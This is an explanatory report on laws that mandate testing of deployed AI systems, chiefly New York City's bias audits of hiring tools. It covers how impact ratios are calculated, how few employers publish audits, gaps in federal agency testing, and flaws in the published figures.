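# How well mandated periodic testing of deployed AI systems works

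## What do laws that mandate AI testing require?

A testing mandate is a legal duty to test an AI system that is already in use, usually on a fixed schedule, and to report the results. Few such laws exist. New York City has required yearly bias audits of some hiring software since 2023. Illinois requires employers that rely only on AI to screen video interviews to report the race and ethnicity of their applicants. Washington State allows its public agencies to use face recognition systems only if outsiders can test them, and the US Attorney General must annually check the tool that predicts which federal prisoners will reoffend. These duties fall partly on deployers and partly on vendors. Deployers are the organisations that use AI systems to make or support decisions, such as employers and police forces, and vendors are the companies that build and sell the systems.

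A mandate of this kind can improve a system only through a chain of steps:

1. The law covers the system. Someone, often the deployer itself, decides whether a given tool meets the legal definition.
2. Someone chooses the test set, meaning the cases on which to try the system, and the metric, meaning the quantity to calculate.
3. Someone runs the test. This may be the deployer, the vendor, a hired auditor or a public body.
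4. The deployer or the tester reports the result to an authority, to the public or to both.
5. An authority checks that the test took place and that the figures are sound.
6. If the result is bad, the deployer or the vendor corrects the system or withdraws it.

A testing mandate fails if any one of its steps fails. Even a careful audit changes nothing if nobody has to act on the results, and a strict duty to act doesn't help people screened out by a tool the law doesn't cover. Lawmakers have defined some of these steps in detail and others hardly at all.

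### Tests, audits and impact assessments

In a test, someone runs the system on a set of cases, or takes records of what it did, and computes a number. An audit is usually broader. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define it as a systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria fixed in advance. It may include many tests and also cover an organisation's internal practices. An impact assessment is mainly a written document in which an organisation sets out what a system is for, whom it could harm and how to reduce the harm. Canadian federal institutions, for example, must answer a questionnaire before they put an automated decision system into production. Cen and Alur counted 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation in it. An official could in principle answer such a questionnaire without running the system.

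The labels in the statutes only loosely follow these distinctions. The minimum "bias audit" that New York law requires is a short test, which consists of counting applicants and doing a few divisions.

Auditors also differ in their relationship to the organisation they audit. Cen and Alur call an auditor internal if it belongs to the organisation, external if it is independent but works under contract to the organisation, and third-party if it has no such contract, as with a regulator or a journalist. New York's law requires external auditors.

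Laws also differ in when they require testing. A test before use can keep a bad system from reaching anyone, but the deployer has no records of its own yet, so the test has to use cases from elsewhere. A periodic test can draw on what the system did to real people, and it can catch changes, for instance after the vendor updates the software or different kinds of people start to apply. Some laws combine the two. The European Union's AI Act, as Cen and Alur summarise it, requires an assessment of high-risk systems before sale and after any substantial modification, with monitoring in between. New York requires an audit before first use and every year after that.

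### New York City's Local Law 144

The New York City Council passed *Local Law No. 144* in November 2021, and it became law without the mayor's signature. It took effect in January 2023, but the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, needed three drafts to settle the detailed rules and did not begin enforcement until July 5, 2023.

The law applies to any "automated employment decision tool". This means software, derived from machine learning, statistics or similar techniques, that issues a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in screening candidates for a job or promotion. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits "substantially" to three situations: the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other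 criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means, including human judgement. An employer that gives a software score the same weight as an interviewer's rating, and never lets the score override other findings, falls outside the law. Usually only the employer knows how much weight it gives the score.

The law also excludes formulas whose inputs and weights a manager set entirely by hand, because a computer must have identified them at least in part. Software that only transcribes interviews is not covered either. The agency's answers to common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), also exclude searches of a résumé bank for people who have not applied. The audit requirement does cover tools used before the final hiring decision, including those that only sort résumés at the first stage, if the job has a link to an office in the city.

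The audit mainly compares how the tool treats different groups. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women, so the impact ratios are 0.5/0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women.

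Under the four-fifths rule in US employment law, federal enforcement agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice puts one group at a disadvantage. In the example, the ratio for women is exactly 0.8. If the tool had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78, which is below the threshold. The rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, has described it as "merely a rule of thumb".

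Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, then calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who scored above that median. The impact ratio is the group's scoring rate divided by the highest group's. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection illustrated this with made-up results for a tool that rates applicants for "culture fit". In its example, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women scored above the median, a ratio of 0.82 for women. The gaps by race were wider, with 64.2% of Hispanic or Latino applicants and 37.5% of white applicants above the median, a ratio of 0.58 for white applicants. For Asian women the ratio was 0.33. An employer with real results like these could publish them and keep using the tool.

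Auditors must do the calculation separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, which gives 14 combined groups in the agency's examples. A single result can change a small group's ratio substantially. In the agency's example for a selection tool, the impact ratio for Native American or Alaska Native women is 0.789, just under four-fifths, but the tool advanced seven of 17 applicants in that group, and one more would have raised the ratio to about 0.9. An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give the reason, the number of applicants and their rate. The audit must also state how many people it left out because their sex or race was unknown. The required calculations do not cover age or disability. Gerchick and colleagues cite an earlier study of the public comments on the rules, in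 which Groves and colleagues attributed both that omission and the form of the definition to industry lobbying.

The law takes its categories of sex and race from the EEO-1, a workforce report that employers file with the EEOC. In July 2026 the EEOC proposed to abolish the EEO-1 reports. It also plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reported that the official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. By October the proposal was with the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The city's impact ratio would remain, because the formula is in the city's own rules. But if the EEO-1 is abolished, the local law will define its groups by reference to a report that no longer exists, and the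 council may have to spell them out in the law.

An audit starts with "historical data", the records of real use of the tool, from one employer or pooled from several. An employer may rely on other employers' records only if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use "test data", the law's term for data from any other source. The city has set no standard for test data and no threshold for statistical significance, so the auditor decides when there are too few records. The city forbids auditors to use software to guess applicants' race or sex.

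The auditor must be independent, which rules out anyone who helped build, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or the vendor, or has a direct or material financial interest in either. The city does not license auditors or keep an approved list. A vendor may commission an audit of its own product and pass the audit to customers, but the employer remains legally responsible.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the results, or a link to one, on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, rates and impact ratios for each group. The employer must keep it up for six months after last using the tool, but does not have to file it with the city.

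Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days before using such a tool, that they will use it and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. Under the statute, the notice should allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process, but the agency's rules specify that employers do not have to provide one.

Under New York City's Local Law 144, a first violation carries a penalty of at most $500, and later violations carry between $500 and $1,500. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, as is each failure to notify a candidate. The *Automated Employment Decision Tools Penalty Schedule* sets the standard amounts at $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 after that. Employers incur these penalties for using a tool without an audit, a published summary or proper notice, but not for a bad audit result, because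 the law sets no pass mark. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the audit duty, says in its answers to common questions that the law does not require an employer to stop using or change a tool whose audit seems to show a disparate impact. Federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply, and a candidate can still sue. The department does not decide discrimination claims and refers them to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

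### Illinois, Washington State and the federal prisons

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 102-0047*, in force since January 2022, covers employers that rely solely on AI analysis of video interviews to decide whom to interview in person. They must report the race and ethnicity of the applicants they invite, do not invite, and hire. Employers do not need an auditor; they send the raw figures to a state department, which checks the data for racial bias.

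Washington's face recognition statute applies to state and local agencies. One section, the Washington State Legislature's *Performance differences across subpopulations* (2020), requires vendors to provide a technical means for independent tests of accuracy and of unfair differences between groups, but does not require anyone to run them. Another section, *Notice of intent*, requires each agency to publish an accountability report that covers its own periodic testing and the system's false match rate. State agencies file their reports with the Technology Services Board, which, according to WaTech's *Facial Recognition* page, must post them.

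The oldest of the four mandates is the federal First Step Act of 2018, which requires the Attorney General to review and validate the prison system's risk assessment every year and publish the results (relevant section reproduced by FindLaw). The Department of Justice developed PATTERN, the tool now used for the assessment, so the government develops, deploys and tests the same system.

| Mandate | Who must test | What | How often | Who sees the result | What follows from a bad result |
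|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The employer, through an independent auditor | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Before use, then yearly | The public, in a summary on the employer's website | Nothing under this law |
| Illinois, AI video interviews | The employer reports figures; a state department analyses them | Race and ethnicity of applicants invited, not invited and hired | Yearly | The department, then the governor and legislature | Nothing in the act |
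| Washington State, face recognition | The agency, in operation; outsiders may test through the vendor's interface | Accuracy, and differences in it between groups | Periodically; report updated every two years | The public and a legislative authority see the agency's report; the vendor receives independent results | If an independent test finds material unfair differences, the vendor must carry out a mitigation plan within 90 days |
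| Federal prisons, First Step Act | The Attorney General | Predictive validity, and differences in reoffending between groups with the same classification | Yearly | The public and Congress | The Attorney General must make the revisions he or she judges appropriate, to reduce disparities as far as possible |

### Accuracy and group differences

The two hiring laws, in New York and Illinois, require different measurements from the other two mandates. Their figures only compare how groups fare, and do not measure whether the software picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose candidates by lottery would do very well in its audit, because in a large sample its impact ratios would be close to 1 for every group. A low ratio does not by itself show that a tool has misjudged anyone.

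The federal hiring guidelines set out how an employer can show that a selection procedure with an adverse impact is still job-related and consistent with business necessity. New York's rules adopt the guidelines' ratio for measuring adverse impact but leave out this validation step.

In Washington and in the federal prisons, the tests cover accuracy and compare how well the system works for each group. For a face recognition system, this means checking whether it mistakes one person for another more often among, say, darker-skinned women than lighter-skinned men. For the prison tool, it means checking whether people with the same classification reoffend at similar rates in each group. Suppose that 30% of the "medium risk" prisoners in one group reoffend after release and 45% of those in another. The label then stands for two different levels of risk, a fault known as differential prediction.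 Comparing how many prisoners in each group received the label would not reveal it.

The hiring laws may not require tests of accuracy partly because accuracy is harder to measure in hiring. A tester of face recognition can use photographs of people whose identity is known, and prison authorities can eventually find out who was arrested again. An employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done in the job. Calculating selection rates requires only records of who applied, who advanced, and each applicant's sex and race.

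## How many organisations report the required test results?

Few employers report the results that New York City and Illinois require. Researchers spent 18 months searching for New York's bias audits and found reports from 31 organisations, and Illinois received no figures from any employer for three years in a row. These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because nobody outside the companies knows how many employers the laws cover. US federal agencies are a useful comparison because a White House policy requires them to test some of their AI systems, and most must also list their systems, tested or not.

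### The search for New York's audits

New York employers do not file their audits with the city, so anyone counting them has to search individual websites. Early counts varied with how thoroughly people searched. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported in September 2023 that the Cybersecurity Law Report, a trade publication, had found five companies with public results through its own searches and tips from lawyers and auditors. A month earlier, a team from Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society had found reports from 14 employers, plus five reports from software vendors, which the law does not require to publish anything.

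The same team then ran a larger check, reported in *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). They trained 155 Cornell students to search as a job applicant would. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, the students looked for audits and candidate notices from 391 employers, and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers reviewed the students' findings and discarded documents that were neither audits nor notices. They also emailed employers, through the non-profit Consumer Reports, to ask whether the search had missed anything.

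They found audit reports from 18 of the 391 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice. Eleven employers had published both. Some employers had posted the same report as their vendor, so the 18 audit reports included only 13 different documents.

The students probably missed some audits. They clicked through an average of 19 pages when looking for one, and often ran out of time. Large employers' sites were full of privacy notices, diversity statements and pay audits that looked similar, and only 31% of the documents that students took for possible bias audits were bias audits. Two of the 26 employers that answered the students' emails had an audit report that the students had missed. If the same share of all employers for which the students found no audit had one, the total would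 be about 12% of the sample. That is likely too high, since employers with an audit had more reason to reply. The figure for notices is less reliable than the figure for audits, because employers may send notices directly to applicants and the students did not apply for jobs.

The choice of employers has the opposite effect, inflating the share found to publish an audit. The researchers took most of the names from the university careers office's list of organisations that had hired recent Cornell graduates, then added the country's top 100 internship providers and the employers their earlier search had identified. After removing businesses far from New York, they had 511 names and drew 391 at random. If all 14 known publishers were among the 511, about 11 of them would have been in the sample. That would leave only seven or so publishers among the other 380 employers, or 2%. Some of the 14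 may have been on the careers office's list anyway, in which case adding them made less difference. On any of these assumptions, the great majority of the employers had no audit that a determined applicant could find.

Gerchick and colleagues tried to find every published audit instead of sampling employers. They searched periodically for 18 months from July 2023, when the city started enforcement, for hundreds of hours in total. They checked careers pages, job advertisements, privacy policies and auditors' websites, and refined their search terms as they learned how auditors worded the documents. Finding one audit on an auditor's site sometimes led them to several more.

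Researchers collected 44 reports published up to early November 2024. A report can cover several tools or types of job, and together these contained 116 separate audits, conducted by eleven auditors. The reports were posted by 31 organisations, but some of these were vendors, so fewer than 31 were employers. About 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, had an audit in the collection, or around ten companies.

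Gerchick and colleagues compare that 2% with the more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies that, according to an industry report, use applicant tracking software. The comparison may exaggerate the gap. Such software stores and organises applications, and although it often includes AI features, a company can leave them off or give the scores too little weight to fall under the law. Some of these companies may also have had no jobs to fill in New York.

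The record of yearly renewal is also incomplete. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 and could match 13 of them with a successor from 2024. The other 12 are not necessarily violations, because an employer that has stopped using its tool does not owe another audit, and one whose tool was audited in December 2023 was not yet late when the count ended. Still, at most 19 of the 44 reports date from 2024, so publication doesn't seem to have increased as employers got used to the law.

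Old audits also disappear. Some employers and auditors overwrote the old report by posting the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared after the researchers extracted its figures but before they went back to check them, so they had to drop it from the data.

The study's count appears to be the latest, and it is now two years old. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), where two of the researchers work, runs a crowd-sourced tracker of the audits. The tracker was still active in March 2026, according to its entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide directory, *Tracking Local Law 144 bias audits*.

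### Null compliance

If an employer's website has no audit on it, the employer may be breaking the law or the law may not apply to it. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. The term describes what outsiders can know, and the employer itself may know whether it complies.

Null compliance makes it impossible to calculate a compliance rate. The 18 audits published by the 391 employers in the Cornell sample would represent 90% compliance if the law covered only 20 of those employers, but 9% if it covered 200. Even a published audit doesn't prove that the law applied, because some firms have their tools audited out of caution or to protect their reputation. One employer in the sample posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the tool was not an automated employment decision tool.

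Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons why an employer's audit or notice cannot be found. The employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have an audit and be keeping it private. It may have sent its notices by email or post, or it may have put the documents where nobody looks.

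Some employers surely do not use these tools. Surveys suggest that AI is common in recruitment, but they also count software that schedules interviews or summarises résumés. Wright and colleagues know of no reliable figure for the tools the law covers. The law may also have reduced their use. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law.

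There is better evidence that employers decide the law does not apply to them. Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 gave that answer. The group is small and self-selected, and an employer with an audit to hide would have been unlikely to reply. The answer also doesn't distinguish employers that have no tool from those that have one but give it little weight. But Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Bias Laws Limited by Lack of Transparency in Tools* (2024) also attributed the small number of audits to the city's strict definition, which had let most employers conclude that they were exempt. The definition depends on how much weight an employer gives a tool's score, so two employers can use the same product on the same applicants and only one of them will need an audit.

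An employer can also legally avoid being covered by the law by reducing the software's formal role in hiring. It might ask a recruiter to review the software's ranking, or write a policy under which the score counts for no more than the interview. If the recruiter really considers each application, the law has had a useful effect without an audit. If the recruiter approves whoever is at the top of the list, applicants are no better off and have lost the audit as well. An outsider can't tell which has happened, because the employer's website shows no audit results in either case.

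Some employers seem to have misread the New York law in their own favour. Several told applicants on their websites that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but Wright and colleagues point out that this isn't enough to exempt them.

Audit providers have given direct testimony that some employers withhold audits. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law. Several audit providers said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it, as Wright and colleagues report. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down its report before the students began to search. An archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer their questions, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York. Employers withholding bad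 results could also explain why the ratios in published audits are mostly high.

Employers gain little from reporting a good result, because there is no pass mark to meet, while a bad result could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise clients to risk a city fine instead. They put the theoretical maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and argue that a discrimination case can cost much more. However, the one settlement over an automated hiring system that they cite, between the EEOC and the company iTutorGroup, was for $365,000. Employers who expect the city never to notice would therefore save money by not reporting, but it isn't clear that they would if the city imposed the maximum fine.

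An employer that uses a tool for New York jobs without publishing its audit is breaking the law, even if its lawyers advised against publishing or it has never heard of the law. Nobody has measured how common this is. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has said it sees no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the 32 companies it had reviewed were already known to have published audits.

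On balance, employers' own decisions about scope probably explain most of the silence. An employer that wants to avoid publishing a bad result can decide that it is exempt before it pays an auditor, which is cheaper than commissioning an audit and hiding it. Withheld audits probably explain a smaller part, but this is a guess from thin evidence. Better evidence exists, mostly in private hands:

| Explanation | Records that would test it | Who has them |
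|---|---|---|
| The employer uses no scoring tool | Lists of customers that hire in New York City, with the scoring features each has switched on | Vendors |
| The tool carries too little weight to fall under the law | Logs of how often recruiters advance low scorers or reject high scorers | Employers and vendors |
| The employer added human review to escape the law | Hiring policies and software settings from before and after July 2023, and the time recruiters spend on each application | Employers |
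| The employer has an audit and withholds it | Client lists, for comparison with the published audits | Auditors |
| The employer ignores the law or does not know of it | Internal correspondence and sworn statements | Employers |

The recruiters' logs would be especially informative because they would show how often recruiters depart from the software's ranking. If they almost never do, it is hard to argue that the score is one factor among equals, whatever is in the written policy. Some agreement is still likely, because a good tool and a good recruiter will often prefer the same people. A fairer test would hide the scores from recruiters for a random set of applications and see how much their choices changed.

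Lawmakers could also make it easier to measure how many employers comply. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, no matter how the employer claims to use it, and would have employers send audits in a standard format to a common repository. A list of a vendor's customers would then be almost enough to show who owed an audit. However, employers who barely glance at the scores would have to pay for audits too. A milder option would be to let employers keep deciding whether a scoring tool is exempt, but make them file a signed explanation whenever they decide that it is.

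### Illinois and the word "solely"

Illinois employers send their figures to a single state body, the Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity, so nobody has to search websites for them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Report of demographic data*, the section that contains the duty, requires employers to report each December on the 12 months to the end of November. The department's own report is due by July 1.

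The Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity had no employer data to analyse for the three years to November 2024. In June 2023 its director, Richards (2023), told the legislature in a letter that employers had reported no data for the year to November 2022. Richards (2024) reported the same for the following year, and the department's *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2025) again recorded no data for the year to November 2024. The department produced another report in June 2026, but the catalogue entry for the *2026 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2026) describes the duty without giving a result, so the lack of data is certain only up to November 2024.

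The zeros are exact, but they are still a case of null compliance. The word *solely* makes the Illinois duty much narrower than New York's. The New York law covers an employer if the score outweighs everything else, but an Illinois employer has no such duty if another factor plays a real part in the decision. The wording may also exclude an employer whose next round is a live video call, since the applicant is not being considered for an "in-person" interview.

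It is quite possible that no employer in Illinois meets this test. Wright and colleagues, writing about hiring software in general, knew of no vendor whose tools fully replaced human discretion. An employer that did meet it would have to tell the state that software alone had turned its applicants away, which few would want to put in writing. It could avoid doing so by having someone watch a few of the recordings. The act gave employers little other guidance. Before the legislature added the reporting duty, the law firm Hunton noted in *Illinois Seeks to Impose Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* that the text did not define "artificial intelligence" and had no provision for enforcement.

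Simple non-compliance is harder to rule out in Illinois than in New York, because there are no published reports to show what employers do. The department could ask the vendors of video interview software which Illinois employers let the software reject people automatically. If dozens do, employers have been ignoring the law since it took effect, but if none do, the reporting duty covers a practice that doesn't exist in the state.

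### Federal agencies and their inventories

A 2020 executive order required US federal agencies to keep inventories of their uses of AI, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the rules for the latest round in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). Agencies had until December 22, 2025 to list every use, from systems still in development to retired ones, including software they had bought and AI inside larger products. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies were exempt.

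The testing duty comes from another OMB document, memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, which is a policy for agencies rather than a statute. In it, OMB directs agencies to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could have significant effects on the public. These include testing before deployment, an impact assessment and monitoring for harm afterwards. Agencies had 365 days to document that they complied. They may grant waivers, but according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* they must report each one to OMB and disclose it to the public.

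Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported that the 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, more than double the 1,757 of the year before. Most of the 2025 uses were still in development or on trial. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the government technology news site FedScoop that the growth probably came from both better reporting and new uses, "and also NASA", whose list had grown enormously.

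AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent website's version of the data, lists 445 high-impact uses, about an eighth of the total. Its compilers classed testing before deployment as established for 45 of them, or 10%. Agencies may have tested some of the other 400. They described testing of some systems as in progress or not applicable, and for others they left the answer blank, which the compilers did not count as a "no". Agencies also filed their answers months before the compliance deadline, when systems still in development might not have been ready to test. The 10% is best read as a minimum from an early stage, and it depends on how the compilers sorted answers that agencies had phrased in their own ways.

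Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put the practices in place or stop using the systems. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Labor, State and Veterans Affairs departments had met the requirements, as had NASA, the General Services Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency. Others still had steps to finish, some had reclassified uses, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that parts of the Justice Department had not completed their assessments but said the work was under way. In the same article, Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that it was extremely hard to tell who was doing the auditing or stress testing.

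Under the Biden administration's rules, which M-25-21 replaced, OMB had already granted agencies year-long extensions for 206 AI uses, according to *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*, a blog post by BABL AI, which sells audits. The agencies had cited the difficulty of arranging independent evaluations and completing impact assessments. They had a direct order from the White House and no shareholders to answer to, so some of the private employers who told researchers nothing may also have found the work harder than lawmakers expected.

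The federal inventory's testing field records only whether an agency has tested a system, whereas a New York audit contains figures. But the inventory is much better at showing which systems haven't been tested, because an untested system still has an entry, and an agency that is late has to leave the field blank or say that testing is unfinished.

But agencies decide for themselves which uses are high-impact, so they have some of the same discretion as New York's employers. FedScoop found that the number of high-impact uses disclosed varied substantially between agencies. The reclassifications around the deadline may have been honest corrections made after officials looked at a system more closely, or a way to avoid the work. In New York, an employer that makes the equivalent decision leaves no record. If a reclassified federal system stays in the inventory, a journalist or an inspector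 can compare it with similar systems at other agencies and ask why only some count as high-impact.

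## What do the published bias audits measure, and what do they miss?

New York's bias audits measure how often a hiring tool favours applicants from each group. Most published impact ratios are above 0.8, so under the four-fifths rule they are not evidence of adverse impact. But the ratios leave out applicants whose race or sex is unknown, often depend on a cut-off that employers do not use, and can hide large gaps between groups in individual jobs. The law also doesn't require anyone to test whether the tool picks good employees.

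### Reported impact ratios

Two counts of the published results seem to disagree. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance*, counted 386 impact ratios in the 13 different reports they had found by late 2023. Only nine (2.3%) were below 0.8, though the usual summary is that 96% were above it. Gerchick and colleagues, whose collection runs to November 2024, found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

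The two figures can both be true because one is a share of individual ratios and the other is a share of whole audits. A complete audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about 42% of complete audits would have at least one low ratio (1 − (377/386)^23). This is only a rough check, because real ratios are not independent and the later collection is much larger. Gerchick and colleagues also counted each breakdown separately, treating a tool's results by race as one set and its results by sex as another. Of these sets, 23% had a low ratio.

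All of the low ratios came from breakdowns by race or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. Some groups in these breakdowns are small, so chance matters more. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a group of white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern. Some of the low ratios are therefore probably noise, but the required calculations don't include a test of statistical significance to help readers tell which.

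Auditors told Groves and colleagues, in interviews that Wright and colleagues cite, that many and perhaps most hiring tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. This roughly matches the published audits, 53% of which have at least one low ratio. Only nine of the 386 individual ratios are low, but the auditors were talking about whole tools.

Gerchick and colleagues also found an impact ratio above 1 in 54% of audits. This should be impossible under the city's definition, because the denominator is the highest rate of any group. These auditors had divided by some other group's rate, which makes every ratio look better than it should. Suppose three groups have selection rates of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.42. The correct ratio for the third group is 0.42/0.60 = 0.70, but an auditor who divides by 0.50 gets 0.84.

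Most of the ratios above 1 come from one firm, DCI Consulting Group. It audited tools from the vendor HireVue for JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, and combined the data in a way that sometimes made the comparison group one that did not have the highest selection rate. Some of these employers' reports also seem to repeat the same underlying results, so the percentages may count one analysis several times. In the one other case, the auditor apparently compared everyone with the group that had the highest selection rate among those making up more than 2% of applicants, and a smaller group had a higher rate. That method is defensible because it prevents a handful of applicants from setting the standard for everyone else, but its ratios are not comparable with those in other audits.

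In some audits, a high selection rate is bad for the applicant. HackerRank, which sells coding tests, published audits of a plagiarism detector and an image analysis tool, both of which select people for an outcome that applicants want to avoid. The group with an impact ratio of 1 is the one these tools select most often. Gerchick and colleagues left both tools out of their analysis of the ratios, but a job applicant reading such an audit could easily misinterpret it.

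### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some of the applicants. In several audits, this information was incomplete for more than half of the applicants. The law requires the auditor to report the number of these applicants, but the impact ratios exclude them.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing applicants could change each ratio. Take a group with n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and suppose that m applicants have no recorded race. At one extreme, all m belong to this group and the tool rejected every one of them, so the group's true selection rate is s/(n + m). At the other, all m belong to the group and the tool selected them all, which gives (s + m)/(n + m). The true rate lies somewhere between:

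s/(n + m) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + m)/(n + m)

Dividing both ends by the rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio. Suppose the tool selected 40 of group A's 100 known applicants, another 50 applicants have no recorded race, and group B, the most selected group, has a rate of 0.45. The published ratio for group A would be 0.40/0.45 = 0.89. But group A's true rate could be as low as 40/150 = 0.27 or as high as 90/150 = 0.60, so its ratio could be anywhere from 0.59 to 1.33. At the top of that range, group A would be the most selected, and group B would have a ratio of 0.75. The audit is therefore consistent with a serious disadvantage for either group.

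Gerchick and colleagues calculated this lower bound for every published ratio with the necessary figures, and 70% of the bounds were below 0.8. The share of actual ratios below 0.8 may be smaller, because the calculation assumes that the tool rejected every missing applicant and assigns all of them to each group in turn, although they can't belong to every group at once. For very small groups, such as Native Hawaiians, even a few missing applicants make almost any ratio possible.

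The researchers also tried the milder assumption that the missing applicants have the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones. In the example, if the group makes up a fifth of the known applicants, it gets ten of the missing 50. Its selection rate then lies between 40/110 and 50/110, and its impact ratio between 0.81 and 1.01. Under this assumption, 28% of the lower bounds in the published audits were below 0.8. That is well above the share of reported ratios below 0.8 in the earlier count, but the lower bounds again reflect the worst case for whom the tool rejected. The researchers doubt that the missing applicants resemble the others, because people may have reasons for not stating their race.

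Auditors could narrow these ranges without collecting new data. The tool has a result for every applicant, so the auditor can count how many applicants of unknown race it selected. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits include this figure. Suppose that in the example the tool selected 20 of the missing 50 and rejected 30. In the worst case for the group, it includes all 30 rejected applicants and none of the 20 selected, which gives a selection rate of 40/130. The best case is the reverse, which gives 60/120. The range for the impact ratio shrinks from 0.59–1.33 to 0.68–1.11, which is still wide.

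Some auditors and vendors have drawn much firmer conclusions than the data allow. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even though data on race or sex were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version of the audit did not seem to give the number of applicants in each group or the number with missing information.

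### Estimating race from names and addresses

Another way to deal with missing data is to estimate people's race. New York forbids its auditors to do this, but Colorado has proposed to require it of life insurers. A 2021 Colorado law, SB 21-169, targets unfair discrimination through insurers' use of outside consumer data and algorithms that draw on them. In September 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance published its *Draft Proposed Algorithm and Predictive Model Quantitative Testing Regulation*. The draft would require insurers to estimate the race or ethnicity of everyone who had applied for cover since they began using outside data, and then test whether their decisions to offer cover were unfairly discriminatory.

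The draft specifies a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which needs only a name and a location. It starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname. It then adjusts for how common the first name is in each racial group, and for how likely members of each group are to live in the applicant's neighbourhood:

P(race | surname, first name, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(place | race)

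Suppose an applicant's surname is equally common among Black and white people, their first name is twice as common among Black people, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black rather than white are then 2 × 3 = 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. The method will be wrong about many individuals, and it assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated within each racial group.

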